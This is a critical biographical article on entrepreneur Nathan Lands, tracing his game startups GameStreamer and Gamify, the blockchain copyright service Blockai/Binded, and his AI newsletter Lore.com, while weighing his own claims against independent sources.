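# Nathan Lands: from game startups to Lore.com and The Next Wave

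## Early ventures in games: virtual goods, GameStreamer and Gamify

Nathan Lands is an American entrepreneur who founded Lore.com and co-hosted The Next Wave, a podcast about artificial intelligence (AI) from the business-software company HubSpot. Before Lore.com, he traded goods inside online games, helped run a company that sold PC games over the internet, and founded a firm that offered points and badges to ordinary websites. He also worked on a copyright service that used a blockchain, the kind of shared public ledger behind Bitcoin. His career is interesting mainly as an example of how someone from outside AI research came to explain the subject to a large audience. Most public information about him comes from his own profiles and company press releases. Independent records differ from it on some points, including GameStreamer's funding and the origin of the word "gamify".

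### Virtual goods and Taiwan

Lands first made money from playing games at 15, while living in Alabama, according to his profile on Vator, a website for startup founders and investors. An unsigned profile, me.sh's *Nathan Lands*, is more detailed and probably based on his own account. In that version, he began trading virtual goods (in-game items or currency that players buy and sell for real money) as early as 1999 to pay for technology investments and travel in Asia. He also built a leading guild, a standing team of players, in the fantasy game EverQuest.

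This trade arose in games like EverQuest because their best equipment took weeks of play to get. A player with more time than money could collect it, take payment outside the game and hand it over inside the game. EverQuest opened in March 1999, so the date is plausible. Neither profile includes a figure for Lands's earnings.

In his early twenties, Lands travelled in Asia and studied Mandarin in Taiwan. He later told the games trade magazine MCV/Develop, in the interview *Gamify*, that he had taught English there part-time during a break from startups and had begun to think about what games could do for education. On Vator, he traced the idea to childhood, when he wondered why people could not "level up" in real life.

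### GameStreamer

Lands's first well-documented company was GameStreamer, of Tampa, Florida. Alexander and Graft (2010), in *GameStreamer Execs File Lawsuits Over Trade Secrets, Religious Discrimination*, reported that Tim Roberts formed it in 2008 with technology from an earlier venture, the Phantom games console, which never reached the market. In a press release dated 8 July, GameStreamer named Lands as executive vice president of marketing. The year must be 2009, because the company said it had already worked in secret for over a year and quoted Roberts as chief executive, a post he left in spring 2010.

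In a November release, GameStreamer (2009) called Lands its "EVP & Co-Founder". Other accounts of the founding leave him out. Alexander and Graft mention only Roberts, and Wellfound's *GameStreamer careers*, the company's page on a startup jobs site, lists Roberts and Steig Westerberg, the founder of an earlier streaming company. The release is still decent evidence for Lands's claim, because the company issued it at the time, while Roberts was in charge.

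GameSalad is a different company, from Austin, Texas. *Tan Tran*, a page on GameSalad's site, lists Tran as co-founder and chief executive. No known source connects Lands with GameSalad, and anyone who credits him with it has probably mixed up two similar names.

GameStreamer's main product was the white-label store, an online shop that one company builds and runs and another shows under its own brand. Publishers uploaded their PC games to GameStreamer's system, which added copy protection, handled activation and distributed the games to the stores in the network. The company said in July 2009 that it had more than 3,500 games under contract. A website with plenty of visitors could open a games shop without writing any software. Its owner set the look of the store, chose which titles to feature and received reports on sales and customers, while GameStreamer managed the catalogue, licences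 and downloads.

Lands argued that a store would bring a website profits "superior to traditional advertising", let publishers earn money from their whole catalogue, and let shoppers find games on sites they already liked. GameStreamer wanted partners ranging from retailers to churches, schools and hip-hop sites, each with games to suit its visitors, and planned to launch with ten. The July release left out how GameStreamer, the publisher and the website would divide the price of a game. MCV's *GameStreamer expands into Europe* later reported that the company had opened a data centre in London and was offering the stores to European clients.

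GameStreamer sold its stores together with a separate streaming technology. Normally a buyer had to download and install a whole game before playing. GameStreamer automatically converted the finished retail game into its own format, with no work by the developer. It placed copies on servers in the United States and Europe, close to the players, and sent the game out in blocks. Software tracked how people played each title and changed the order of the blocks to match. A player could start once the first blocks had arrived, while the rest downloaded in the background. The company claimed that this was 90% faster than existing methods, but published no test with the claim.

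OnLive and Gaikai, two better-known companies of the period, instead ran games on remote machines, which sent video to players and received their button presses. This let a cheap computer show a demanding game, but the company needed a powerful machine for every active player, and the connection had to stay fast throughout. GameStreamer's games still ran on the customer's own PC, which had to be good enough to play them. The service reduced waiting time, but that may not have been enough to build a business on. By August 2010, Alexander and Graft noted, streaming was no longer the company's focus. It was selling ordinary downloads through white-label stores, in competition with Steam, the dominant PC games shop, owned by the game developer Valve.

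By then GameStreamer was also in court. In May 2010 Roberts and the finance chief, Terrance Taylor, resigned. The company sued them over trade secrets, trademarks and domain names, and they countersued the chairman, Ronald Westman, for wrongful termination and religious discrimination. Lands does not appear in Alexander and Graft's report, but the countersuit bears on a figure often given in accounts of his career. Both me.sh and Wellfound say GameStreamer raised $10 million, and Wellfound names Westman as the source. Roberts and Taylor alleged in the countersuit that Westman had made 31 loans to the company, worth $8.85 million, on terms that barred it from seeking money elsewhere, and that he used the debt to take control. If they were right, most of the $10 million was borrowed from a single lender, which is not what people usually understand by a startup "raising" money.

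Wellfound's page also has the only detailed explanation of why GameStreamer failed. Its author is not named. The page has four reasons:

- Rights to distribute the top games were too hard to get, and cost over $2 million up front.
- The cost of the network grew steeply with the quality of service.
- Too little set the product apart from Steam to make users switch.
- Steam could afford deeper discounts, because Valve also sold its own games there and kept a larger margin on them.

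The list is believable, and the company's own statements support the second item. In July 2009 it said it had "purposely overbuilt" its system to carry most online game distribution, which meant paying for capacity long before it had the customers to use it. White-label stores also did little about the third problem, since a player who already kept a library of games on Steam had no strong reason to start another on a music site. But the author does not mention the lawsuits, and losing the chief executive and finance chief in the same month would have been serious trouble even without competition from Steam. The company also compares badly with its rivals. By Wellfound's figures, OnLive raised $110 million, while Gaikai raised $30 million and sold to Sony for $380 million.

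### Gamify and its wiki

In April 2010, a month before Roberts resigned, Lands founded Gamify in San Francisco with J. R. Bédard, a software engineer from the document-sharing site Scribd. The date, from a press release by Gamify (2011), suggests that Lands had moved on to Gamify before the GameStreamer dispute reached the courts. The company worked in gamification, the use of game elements such as points, badges and levels in activities that are not games. For example, a shop might give points for each visit, or a training course might show a progress bar and a table of the best students.

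Lands started with the name. He told MCV/Develop that he had watched gamification become popular and bought the domains for Gamify and Gamification.org, along with more than 80 related ones. When the interviewer asked whether that was somewhat opportunistic, Lands replied that "gamify" was the only word that made sense for what the company did.

The product was a "universal gamification platform". Springwise's *Platform adds gaming elements to any website or application* (2011) described the test version that February. Clients could set up rewards, either intangible ones like points and badges or real ones like coupons and prizes. They could paste widgets such as leaderboards and user profiles into any page that allowed JavaScript. They could also add a "game layer" over the whole site, track results as they came in, and test two versions against each other.

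Lands wanted this to grow into an "app store" for gamification, with new rewards, widgets and game mechanics added constantly. He also planned a network of experts whom clients could ask for advice and perhaps hire. When asked which kinds of business he hoped to attract, he answered "Everyone." He said Gamify would not sell its own expertise, so the platform was the likely source of income, but he named no prices.

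The part that caught on was the wiki at Gamification.org, a free reference site that anyone could help write. Less than three months after it opened in November 2010, Gamify said in its *Announcement* that the wiki had 197 pages and was already the most visited resource on gamification. By July 2011 the wiki had more than 600 pages, and Gamify had built a question-and-answer site, a discussion forum and a job board around it. GamesBeat's *Gamify Network’s growth mirrors popularity of gamification* reported that the whole network received 110,000 page views a month. That is modest for a website, but perhaps not for one about a word that few people had heard two years earlier.

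GamesBeat also reported that the company had raised $193,000 from donations and friends. Me.sh calls Gamify's funding "substantial", which seems inconsistent with that figure and with what its competitors had raised. According to GeekWire, BigDoor had raised $13 million by 2012, and Badgeville, a rival founded in 2010, had raised $40 million, about 200 times Gamify's total. This disparity may help explain why Gamify changed course in 2011. It announced a consumer product at Gamify.com, with a first test in August, and GamesBeat no longer counted Badgeville as a direct rival. Lands did not mention the consumer product when he wrote about the company's lessons the following April.

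### The claim to have coined "gamify"

Me.sh credits Lands with coining the word "gamify". Lands was more careful in the MCV/Develop interview, saying that he was the first person he knew of to use it. He said he first used it in private talks with journalists at E3, the games industry's trade fair, "last year". The interview is undated, but it took place after the wiki opened and apparently before the platform's public test, so he meant E3 in June 2010 or, at the earliest, June 2009.

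Other people had used the word well before that. Richard Bartle, who developed the early online game MUD with Roy Trubshaw, searched his old correspondence to find out when he had used it. In *Gamify*, Bartle (2014) quoted a 2002 email in which he said that he "was able to gamify the concept" of Trubshaw's program, and two more uses from 2004. He meant turning something into an actual game, which he noted was different from the later sense of using ideas from games in things that are not games. Lands was therefore not the first person to use the verb, but Bartle's emails do not show who first used it in the later sense.

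*Rethinking Gamification*, by Fuchs, Fizek and colleagues, traces the noun "gamification" to Conundra, a British consultancy that the game designer Nick Pelling founded in 2003. Conundra advised manufacturers on building game features into their products and used the word for this work on its website, in a sense very close to the modern one. Fuchs and colleagues also cite an academic history that puts the first documented use in 2008, while World Wide Words' *Gamification* gives examples from specialist publications from 2005. The sources disagree about the exact year, but all of these dates are earlier than Lands's. Anyone who used the noun very likely had the verb too, and Dictionary.com dates *gamify* to 2000–05.

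Lands did not coin the word, although he may well have come up with it independently. He was still early to use it, since Gamify had its name by April 2010 and World Wide Words found that press use of "gamification" shot up in the second half of that year. In a 2012 article for Vator, Lands wrote that the company began before Google had any results for "gamify", a claim that is hard to check now.

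### The quarrel over badges and the sale to Badgeville

Lands called his competitors "the three B's". He told MCV/Develop that Bunchball were pure consultants, that Badgeville threw "shallow badges on everything", and that BigDoor had a platform but no community. He added that only Gamify had founders from the games industry, and that the others were mostly sales and technology people out to make a quick profit.

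Some of this was salesmanship. Konrad (2011), in *Inside the gamification gold rush*, described Bunchball as a firm that, like Badgeville, supplied tools to its clients, so "pure consultants" was at best an exaggeration. Gamify's own test version also gave prominence to points, badges and leaderboards. Lands had more of a case against Badgeville, since Konrad also reported that it had a reputation for superficial rewards that soon lost their meaning. But in Xconomy's *Badgeville's Radical Idea* (2011), Badgeville's chief executive, Kris Duggan, agreed with a sceptical reporter that game features were no "magic wand" for bad content. By the end of 2011, Gamify and Badgeville were both selling badges and saying much the same thing about good design.

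MCV/Develop's interviewer put the same objection to Lands. If gamification meant virtual rewards, companies could add it to almost any activity without considering game design. Lands accepted that the risk was real, but said the community around the wiki would collect good practice and warn people about mistakes. He also said "survival of the fittest" in the market would eliminate anyone who only handed out shallow badges.

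Neither answer addresses the stronger form of the complaint. The game designer and critic Ian Bogost, whose argument Fuchs and colleagues summarise, held that gamification had little to do with designing games and much to do with exploiting consumers, and that it reduced play to stimulus and response. If he is right, better practice does not help, since a well-designed reward scheme would only exploit people more efficiently. Lands attributed traditional game designers' hostility to fear of change, and compared it with their earlier dislike of social-game companies like Zynga. That may explain some designers' motives, but it does not answer Bogost's argument.

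His more considered Vator article of April 2012 described a spectrum from "light-gamification", which adds little more than points and badges, to products that really feel like games. He saw nothing inherently wrong with the light kind but thought most companies stayed with it because it felt safe. He advised them to work out what would be fun for the user before thinking about business goals, and to consider whether gamification made sense for their business at all. He listed Badgeville as an example of a company that had done well with gamification in software for large firms.

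Two months later Badgeville bought the wiki. Mergr's *Badgeville Acquires Gamification.org* dates the purchase to 21 June 2012 and lists Gamify as the seller. Badgeville confirmed the acquisition in a press release, reposted by Loyalty360, that included it among the company's highlights of 2012. The release went out on 29 January 2013, judging by Gamification.co's *Industrial Strength* (2013), which reported on it the next day. In the release Badgeville also announced a second year of triple-digit revenue growth, which suggests that the shallow badges for which Lands had singled out the company had not yet hurt its sales.

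Badgeville bought Gamification.org, not Gamify itself. Neither Mergr nor Badgeville disclosed a price, so it is unclear whether Gamify's backers recovered their $193,000. According to me.sh, Lands eventually decided that the Gamify platform's potential lay in consulting, the same business he had criticized Bunchball for being in.

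## Blockai and Binded: copyright records on the Bitcoin blockchain

After selling the gamification wiki, Lands turned to Bitcoin. In June 2014 he and William Cotton launched QuickCoin, a Bitcoin wallet connected to Facebook that let users send coins to a friend in two clicks. On his Wellfound profile, Lands calls it the first wallet to use real identity and says users sent more than $150,000 in the first ten days. QuickCoin "never gained traction" after that, according to Pick (2015) in *Blockai Lauches "Netscape for Bitcoin" with Blockchain-Powered Browser*. In CoinDesk's *Blockai Launches 'Netscape for Bitcoin' With Blockchain Browser* (2015), Lands explained that many people received bitcoin and then "didn't do anything with it, ever".

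Lands launched a test version of Blockai in February 2015 to give such people something to do. A Bitcoin transaction can carry a short piece of data as well as a payment. Blockai collected this data from the blockchain and showed it in a feed like a social network's, where users could comment on it. Users could also post permanent messages, timestamp documents and send each other tiny payments with a "love button". Lands compared Blockai to Netscape, the browser that introduced many people to the web in the 1990s, and hoped it would grow into an app store, as he had once hoped Gamify would.

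Some critics feared messages of this kind would clog the Bitcoin blockchain. Cotton, then Blockai's chief technology officer, replied that the blockchain held only about 17,400 transactions with such data, totaling around 700 kilobytes. This was a fair answer, but it also meant hardly anyone was using Bitcoin this way. Blockai charged about $0.002 per message, so it would have earned about $35 even if it had handled all 17,400.

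In March 2016 Lands relaunched Blockai as a copyright service. "Artists don't want to send bitcoin," he said in CoinDesk's *Blockai Raises $547k for Blockchain Digital Rights Platform*, but they did want simple proof of ownership. The new version kept the timestamping but hid Bitcoin almost completely from users. Oli Lalonde became co-founder and chief technology officer. The company's larger aim, according to a post excerpted in RightsTech's *Blockai* (2016), was to fix the web's lack of a simple way to find out who owns a file.

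### Registering one photograph

Suppose a photographer has just finished a picture of a bridge and drags the file onto Blockai's page.

1. Blockai runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short code, its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same code, and working back from the code to the picture is practically impossible.
2. Blockai sends a Bitcoin transaction from its own wallet, with a record of the file in the attached data.
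3. Computers on the Bitcoin network add the transaction to a block, which they do about every ten minutes. Each block has a timestamp and the hash of the block before it, so anyone who changed an old entry would have to redo all the later blocks as well.
4. Blockai issues a certificate with the fingerprint, the date, the file's size and type, and details that link the record to the photographer's name and email address.

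The picture itself does not go on the blockchain because the blocks are too small, according to 張 (2018) in *著作権登録およびコンテンツ利用におけるブロックチェーン技術の活用可能性と課題*, an article in a Japanese law journal. The photographer therefore has to keep the original file. Years later, she can put it through the same function, and if the result matches the code on the blockchain, anyone can confirm without relying on Blockai that the file existed by the date of that block.

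But the match does not show that she took the picture. A stranger could save it from Instagram, upload the copy and receive a similar certificate in his own name. Her earlier date would help her if she had registered before publishing, but if she had never registered, his would be the only certificate. Imaging Resource's *Putting power in the hands of photographers, Binded launches* (2017) raised this problem more than a year after the relaunch, when the company was still developing machine-learning tools against fraud. The date may not help her much either. Paul Horbal, a lawyer interviewed for Bitcoin Magazine's *Is Blockchain-Powered Copyright Protection Possible?*, said that the date of creation is "rarely a major issue" and that the pressing problem is getting stolen copies removed.

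The fingerprint is also of little use for finding those copies, because the smallest change to a file gives a completely different hash. With SHA-256, a common hash function that Bitcoin also uses, the word "hello" gives a code that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. If the stranger crops the picture of the bridge or brightens it slightly, his file's hash no longer matches hers. Addison Cameron-Huff, another lawyer, told Bitcoin Magazine that copyright would probably still cover the altered picture.

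### The limits in an American court

An artist owns the copyright in a work without registering it. In the United States, however, the owner of an American work has to register it with the Copyright Office before suing. Timely registration also allows the owner to claim legal fees and statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of actual loss. Statutory damages can reach $150,000 per image for wilful infringement.

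Lands conceded in The Next Web's *Blockai uses the blockchain to protect your copyright* (2016) that Blockai was not trying to replace government registration for an artist's most important works, and that anyone who wanted "to win money in a lawsuit" still needed it. He thought artists could do a lot without going to court, for example by sending the certificate with a demand to take a picture down. US law already let them make that demand without a certificate, so the certificate's main value was that it looked official.

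Lands was less careful at other times. Heyes's *Blockai Uses Blockchain To Help Change The Face of Copyright Protection* quoted his belief that a Blockai record "would serve as sufficient evidence in a court of law", though he admitted that no case had tested this. Such a record might well be good evidence of a date, but it is weak evidence of authorship. Blockai also gave artists risky advice, telling them that with proof of publication they had five years to register with the government. Registering within five years of publication gives the official certificate more weight as evidence, but an owner who wants statutory damages generally has to register before the infringement starts or within three months of publication.

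Photographers and lawyers attacked the service in 2017. In PetaPixel's *PSA* (2017), the photographer Jack Reznicki called Blockai's slogan "Claim Your Copyright" false and misleading, since artists already own their copyright. John Harrington, who writes business guides for photographers, compared the certificates to "poor man's copyright", the old practice of mailing oneself a copy of one's work and keeping the envelope sealed. The comparison somewhat undersells the technology, because, as 張 notes, people can steam open an envelope and reseal it, and a blockchain entry is far harder to alter. It is legally fair, though, since neither method gives the owner any of the rights that come with official registration.

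In August 2017 the company, by then called Binded, began filing registrations with the Copyright Office for its users. It acknowledged in PetaPixel's *Binded Unveils One Click US Copyright Registration for Photos* (2017) that there was "limited precedent" for using the blockchain in court. In its own test, registering a set of photos took over 22 minutes on the government's site and 9 seconds on Binded's. Lands said this was 1,906 times faster, but by those figures it was about 150 times faster.

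### From a small fee to a free service

At first Blockai charged between $0.20 and $0.50 per registration, after one free trial. Lands told CoinDesk that the fee made people less likely to claim works they did not own. He added that artists liked to see how the company made money, because a company that planned to "figure it out later" might turn to advertising.

About four months later, he told CCN, a cryptocurrency news site, that registration was free and would stay free. Lands had good reasons to drop the fee. Twenty cents would not have stopped a determined thief, and it added up for photographers registering many pictures. The Copyright Office accepted hundreds of pictures in one $55 application, so anyone with more than 275 would have paid Blockai more than the government for much weaker protection. But free registration also removed the only check on false claims that Lands had pointed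 to, and the company did not yet have a replacement.

It also left the company without an obvious source of income. In PetaPixel's *Blockai Rebrands as Binded, Raises $950K More for Copyright Platform*, the company said it would eventually create value for customers and keep a "fair piece" of it, which is close to the vague plan Lands had said artists distrusted. CCN mentioned that Binded might charge for filing with the Copyright Office, but when Binded launched that service a few months later, users paid only the government's fee.

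### Funding and the 10 million records

Blockai funded its free service with money from investors. It raised $547,000 for the 2016 relaunch from Social Starts, Sterling VC, Vectr Ventures and about 15 individuals. In May 2017 it raised another $950,000, bringing the total to about $1.5 million, and changed its name to Binded. The name referred to binding a photographer's name to a picture, but it also suggested a legal force that the records did not have.

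At the same time the company claimed 10 million copyright records since March 2016. This figure is difficult to reconcile with its others:

| When | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the renaming | "over 3 million records" in the database | Company release carried by The Blockchain |
| May 2017 | About 10 million records and 7,000 artists | Lands, in RightsTech's *Binded Aims to Make Copyright ‘Seamless’ on Web* |
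| August 2017 | Over 330,000 copyrights since May | Company release, The Blockchain's *Binded Launches One Click U.S. Copyright Registrations* |
| September 2019 | 15,000 users and "hundreds of thousands of images" registered | Pixsy (2019), the company that bought Binded |

Ten million records from 7,000 artists would average over 1,400 each. This is possible for photographers who imported a whole archive, but it does not fit the buyer's much lower count of images on the blockchain. The 10 million may have included information gathered from elsewhere, since Blockai had said in 2016 that it wanted to collect all copyright data. The company did not explain the number, and the buyer's count is the safer figure for works that people actually registered.

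### The 2016 plan for AI

Lands was publicly linked to AI as early as July 2016, when he told CCN that Blockai was developing AI to make "unique fingerprints for all copyrighted works". He compared this to extending Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material in uploaded videos, to the whole internet. Blockai would start with images and move on to video, music and everything else.

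These would have to be a different kind of fingerprint from the hashes on the blockchain. A content-matching system measures features of the work itself, such as the shapes in a picture or the sounds in a song, and looks for similar measurements in a database. It can therefore recognise a copy in another file format. The drawbacks, according to 張, are that somebody has to build the database first and that the system may confuse very similar works, such as a recording and its remastered version. Such a system could find the cropped copy of the bridge photograph, which would not match the hash, but it could not show who had taken the picture.

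The plan made sense and addressed the problem that Horbal thought mattered more than dates, but it was very ambitious for a company with about half a million dollars. Unlike YouTube, which checks videos on its own servers, Blockai would have had to search everyone else's. The blogger Nate Hoffelder objected that it could not catch pictures inside YouTube videos or on social networks. Blockai did offer a search for copies of registered images, but it was still in public testing in August 2017. The next year, 張 still described the AI as in development.

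Lands was talking about software that recognises existing works, not generative AI, which makes new ones. In 2017 he told Imaging Resource that creativity was "one of the few things that cannot be replaced by modern technology". Public image generators arrived about five years later and made his claim much harder to defend.

### Investors from Japan

The Japanese investors in 2017 included the newspaper Asahi Shimbun, the Tokyo Founders Fund and Mistletoe, an investment firm led by Taizo Son, who founded the games company GungHo. Lands told CCN that Japanese investors would help make Binded's form of copyright record a global standard. Asahi Shimbun was also a possible customer, since it had a large stock of its own material to protect. Takashi Horie, whom Imaging Resource quoted as an investor, said Binded could "greatly simplify" how the newspaper managed its copyrights. Son expected Binded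 to become the platform creators used to earn money from their work.

Japan may have suited the product better than the United States. 張 argues that private proof of authorship is more useful in Japan because official registration has weaker legal effects there. Japanese authors often register only to establish a name or a date, and a blockchain record could do something similar faster and more cheaply. This was a better argument for the service than most the company made at home, though its publicity focused on American photographers.

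Lands's Wellfound profile lists "Japan" among his skills and locations but no job there, so his own statements don't show whether he ever worked in Japan.

### The sale to Pixsy

On 10 September 2019 Pixsy, a company that finds unauthorised uses of photographs and pursues payment for them, announced that it was buying Binded. It closed Binded's platform on 30 September and moved the users to its own. Heles reported in *Asahi Shimbun exits as Pixsy picks up Binded* that the sale gave Asahi Shimbun its exit as an investor. The companies did not disclose the terms, according to Silicon Republic, so there is no way to tell whether Asahi Shimbun made or lost money.

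Lands said in the announcement that the company started in 2017, which leaves out the browser and more than a year of Blockai's copyright service. His Wellfound profile lists 2014 as Binded's start date and still lists him as chief executive.

Pixsy had a clearer way to earn money because it charged for enforcing copyright rather than recording it. PetaPixel reported in 2017 that it took half of what it collected for a photographer. Pixsy also told Binded's users to register with the Copyright Office. Registration had become more important in 2019, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* that owners generally could not sue until the office had acted on their application. Binded had put the usual wait at six to eight months.

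Pixsy promised to maintain the old blockchain registrations. *I used to keep my images on Binded, what happens now?*, a Pixsy help page last updated in 2022, tells former users to click on an image in their Pixsy account to see its record. The entries on the Bitcoin blockchain do not depend on either company, but to check one independently, a photographer needs the exact original file and a way to locate the transaction.

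## Lore.com: the newsletter and the audience on X

Lands's next company, Lore, does not seem to have started as an AI business. His me.sh profile describes him as a founder who wants to "revolutionize the storytelling landscape by empowering creators globally". The profile is undated, but it does not mention AI, so it probably predates 2023, when Lands was presenting Lore as an AI company. It mentions no product either, and the storytelling business may never have got beyond an idea.

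Lands calls himself Lore's founder on his Wellfound profile, but no known source says when he founded it. He probably started Lore after Pixsy bought Binded, which would put the founding between September 2019 and early 2023.

The newsletter started in about mid-October 2022, some six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, if Lands published an issue every week. This estimate is based on issue 28, in which he reported that Replit, a maker of online programming tools, had "today" announced an investment of $97.4 million. That puts the issue in late April 2023. Lands may have skipped weeks, however, which would make the start date earlier. The first issues may not have been about AI. InboxReads, a directory of newsletters, lists a "Lore AI Weekly" about using AI for creative work. It is not certain that this was Lands's newsletter, but if it was, it may have been a transition from the company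 for storytellers to the later business newsletter.

### What Lore called itself

*Generative AI*, a March 2023 ebook for businesses by Tunguz and Lands, described Lore as "an AI media and consulting company". In spring 2024, HubSpot's *Meet your new chief AI officer*, which announced the podcast that Lands was to co-host, called it "an AI holding company". A holding company normally exists to own other companies, but no known source names one that Lore owned. The Elite AI Tools directory entry *Lore*, from about 2025, calls it "a media company", which best fits what Lore is known to have published.

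Lands probably wrote all of the first three descriptions himself. HubSpot and me.sh both introduce him as a technology, entertainment and crypto entrepreneur, involved in virtual goods since 1999 and crypto since 2011. They are unlikely to have chosen the same wording separately, so both probably used a biography that he wrote and later updated. The ebook's description also reads like his own work. It credits him with coining "gamify" and with helping the game designer David Perry on early strategy at Gaikai, GameStreamer's better-funded rival. It also calls Asahi Shimbun, a Binded investor, the oldest newspaper in Japan. Mainichi and Yomiuri are both older, so NVIDIA, the chipmaker that published the ebook, evidently did not check the biography closely.

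By November 2024 the website wechalet.cn had reposted what looks like Lore's own "about" text. In it, the name stands for wisdom "passed down from generation to generation", and the company's mission is to "empower humanity with AI". The logo, made of intertwined Ls, resembles an asterisk, which the text links to a "positive transition" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The text also links the asterisk to the Greek goddess Athena, though her usual emblems are the owl and the olive tree. "Lore" is a more natural name for a storytelling company than for an AI newsletter, and the company may well have come up with this explanation of the name after it changed business.

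### A typical issue

Issue 28 was mainly about music. That month an anonymous producer's imitation of Drake and the Weeknd had spread online, and the singer Grimes had offered to split the royalties with anyone who made a successful song with an AI version of her voice. Lands advised businesses to try the technology, keep up with the law, think about new ways of sharing revenue, and consider AI music for advertising and other work outside the music industry. He added that any company that used Grimes's voice in an advertisement right then would get "instant free press".

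Lands's only lesson on the law was that readers should stay informed, which is thin advice from someone who had spent years running a copyright company. He was more enthusiastic about "Winter's Cold", another AI imitation of Drake. He wrote that it was the first song to convince him that AI could "match or surpass the original musician". Six years earlier, at Binded, he had called creativity one of the few things technology could not replace.

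The rest of the issue was a digest of the week:

- Demonstrations by other people, including a video made with software from Luma and a new style setting for the image generator Midjourney, which Lands had used for the issue's cover.
- A tool of the week. This was HuggingChat, an open-source alternative to ChatGPT, which Lands recommended while warning that it still had "rough edges" and could wander off topic.
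- Business news, such as Replit's investment and Google's merger of its two AI laboratories into Google DeepMind.
- Papers, articles and a TED talk from OpenAI.

Lands wrote for people who wanted to use AI at work and did not need to know how it was built. Someone with ten minutes a week would have learned what had been released and what to try, but few items had much analysis. The item on Replit had the most. Lands thought the company could become very important if its models consistently beat OpenAI's at coding, and he looked forward to software that would build and launch applications by itself. He added that Replit was working with BabyAGI, an early experiment in getting a language model to set and carry out its own tasks, and that Lore had "actively supported" BabyAGI. The disclosure was useful, but he did not explain what the support was.

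### The ebook with NVIDIA

Bojan Tunguz, Lands's co-author, was a senior engineer at NVIDIA and a Kaggle Quadruple Grandmaster, meaning he had reached the top rank in all four categories on the data-science competition site. NVIDIA's *Generative AI* is free and about 35 pages long. After an introduction to machine learning, it has chapters on information management, software, marketing, design, banking, film and games. Most of these chapters list problems, popular tools, example uses, predictions for the coming year and takeaways.

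The introduction is careful in places. It warns readers, for example, not to take the comparison between artificial neural networks and brains too literally. The business case in the preface is much weaker. Tunguz and Lands put generative AI in a table beside earlier technologies:

| Technology | Gain given in the ebook |
|---|---|
| Internet | 10–15% of productivity growth, 1995–2005 |
| Steam power | 25%, for a small factory |
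| Electricity | 35–40%, 1900–1940 |
| Generative AI | 50%, from "a recent MIT study" |

From this they concluded that generative AI could bring the largest productivity gains of any technology so far. But the four numbers measure different things. The first is a share of growth over a decade, the second applies to one small factory, and the third covers forty years. The fourth probably comes from an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, in which professionals did short writing tasks with ChatGPT. A large gain on a half-hour task is real, but it can't be ranked against electricity's effect on an economy.

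The ebook also shows signs of haste. It attributes the same 47-word quotation about companies that fail to adapt to both Dave Rogenmoser, chief executive of the AI writing company Jasper, and Taizo Son. One of the attributions must be a mistake. Son's firm Mistletoe had invested in Binded, and its co-founder Atsushi Taira supplied another of the quotations. Rogenmoser and the head of Scenario, a maker of game art, praised technology that their own companies sold, and the ebook recommends both companies' products.

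Tunguz and Lands expected OpenAI to release GPT-4 within a year, and it did so on 14 March 2023, the same month the ebook is dated. They also expected that within two to five years, startups of one to ten people would perform like companies with 1,000 employees. That period ends in 2028, but it will be hard to say whether they were right because they did not define "perform like".

The ebook promoted both NVIDIA and Lore. Several chapters end with links to NVIDIA's products and to Lore's guides on the same subject. In the closing advice, Tunguz and Lands told companies to try five AI tools, draw up a training plan and subscribe to the Lore newsletter. By then Lore also had a tools directory, a beginner's guide and a glossary. Publication by NVIDIA was valuable advertising for a newsletter that was about five months old, if the October estimate is right.

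### How Lore earned money

aistro's *LORE*, an undated entry in a directory of AI products, describes the newsletter as free, with no premium version. Free newsletters usually earn money by selling sponsorships, but no known source lists a sponsor, a sponsorship price or any revenue for Lore. It is also unknown whether NVIDIA paid Lands for his work on the ebook.

The 2023 biography suggests consulting as the other source of income. This would have made sense, since managers who read in the newsletter that they needed an AI strategy might pay for help with one. Lands had ended up with much the same idea at Gamify. But no client or project of Lore's is known, and aistro noted that visitors could not buy consulting directly on the site. Lore may have earned Lands more through the work it led to, above all the HubSpot podcast, than through the newsletter.

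### Twitter and the size of the audience

Lands used Twitter, which became X in July 2023, together with the newsletter. On the day of issue 28, he posted a thread about AI music and summarized the same material in the newsletter. At the end of the music item, he invited readers who wanted daily updates to follow @NathanLands. He also posted the issue on LinkedIn, with a line directing readers to Lore.com.

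Twitter threads were a cheap way to find new subscribers because a thread can reach people who have never heard of its author. But Twitter's software determines who sees a thread, and an author can lose that reach overnight. The newsletter was a way to keep subscribers, since each email goes to all of them, though it doesn't reach anyone who hasn't already signed up.

Many people were doing this in 2023, and the journalist Max Read complained in *The A.I. business influencer guys must be stopped* about "bullet-point-happy" accounts that filled Twitter with threads on how to earn $3,000 a month with ChatGPT or on the best of 300 new AI products. Read used someone else as his example, and it would be unfair to apply all of his criticism to Lands. Issue 28 has some of the same features, such as numbered insights and a weekly tool, but it doesn't promise easy money.

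It is hard to say how many people Lands reached. No follower count from 2022 or 2023 has been found, and the newsletter figures are later and probably come from Lore's own marketing. Aistro cites a "community of 30K+" at some point after the podcast began in 2024. The directory entry *What is Lore Brief?*, online by January 2026, refers to "35,000+ techno-optimists" who rely on the newsletter and podcast. Neither figure is clearly a count of email subscribers. Even if both are, 35,000 is a respectable readership for a small newsletter but not a leading one in this field. The Rundown AI, a daily newsletter that also began around the time of ChatGPT, advertised more than a million readers by 2025.

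The directories also call Lore "trusted" by NVIDIA, Amazon, Tesla, Microsoft and Google. NVIDIA did publish the ebook, but for the other companies "trusted" may mean only that some employees subscribed.

The evidence from 2022 and 2023 fits a well-connected newsletter writer with a modest following, although Lands's profiles and publicity give the impression that he was a prominent AI commentator in those years. The only evidence of prominence in 2022 is the newsletter's estimated start date. The evidence for 2023 is that NVIDIA put its name on his ebook, he knew other people who were popularising AI online, and at least one reader with no apparent connection to him liked the newsletter. That reader, the blogger Keith Robinson, wrote in *Lore and some thoughts about AI* that he found Lore "helpful" and that learning more about AI was turning his fear of it into curiosity. His post is undated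 and does not mention Lands by name. HubSpot's decision to give Lands a podcast is better evidence of standing, but it came in 2024.

### Lore Brief and the position in 2026

By January 2026 the newsletter had become the "Lore Brief", still weekly and still about practical uses of AI. Lore also offered a leaderboard of tools for coding, writing and design, a step-by-step guide to working with language models, and an index of AI companies with profiles of their teams. The directory entry recommends the newsletter and these resources to professionals, entrepreneurs, students and investors.

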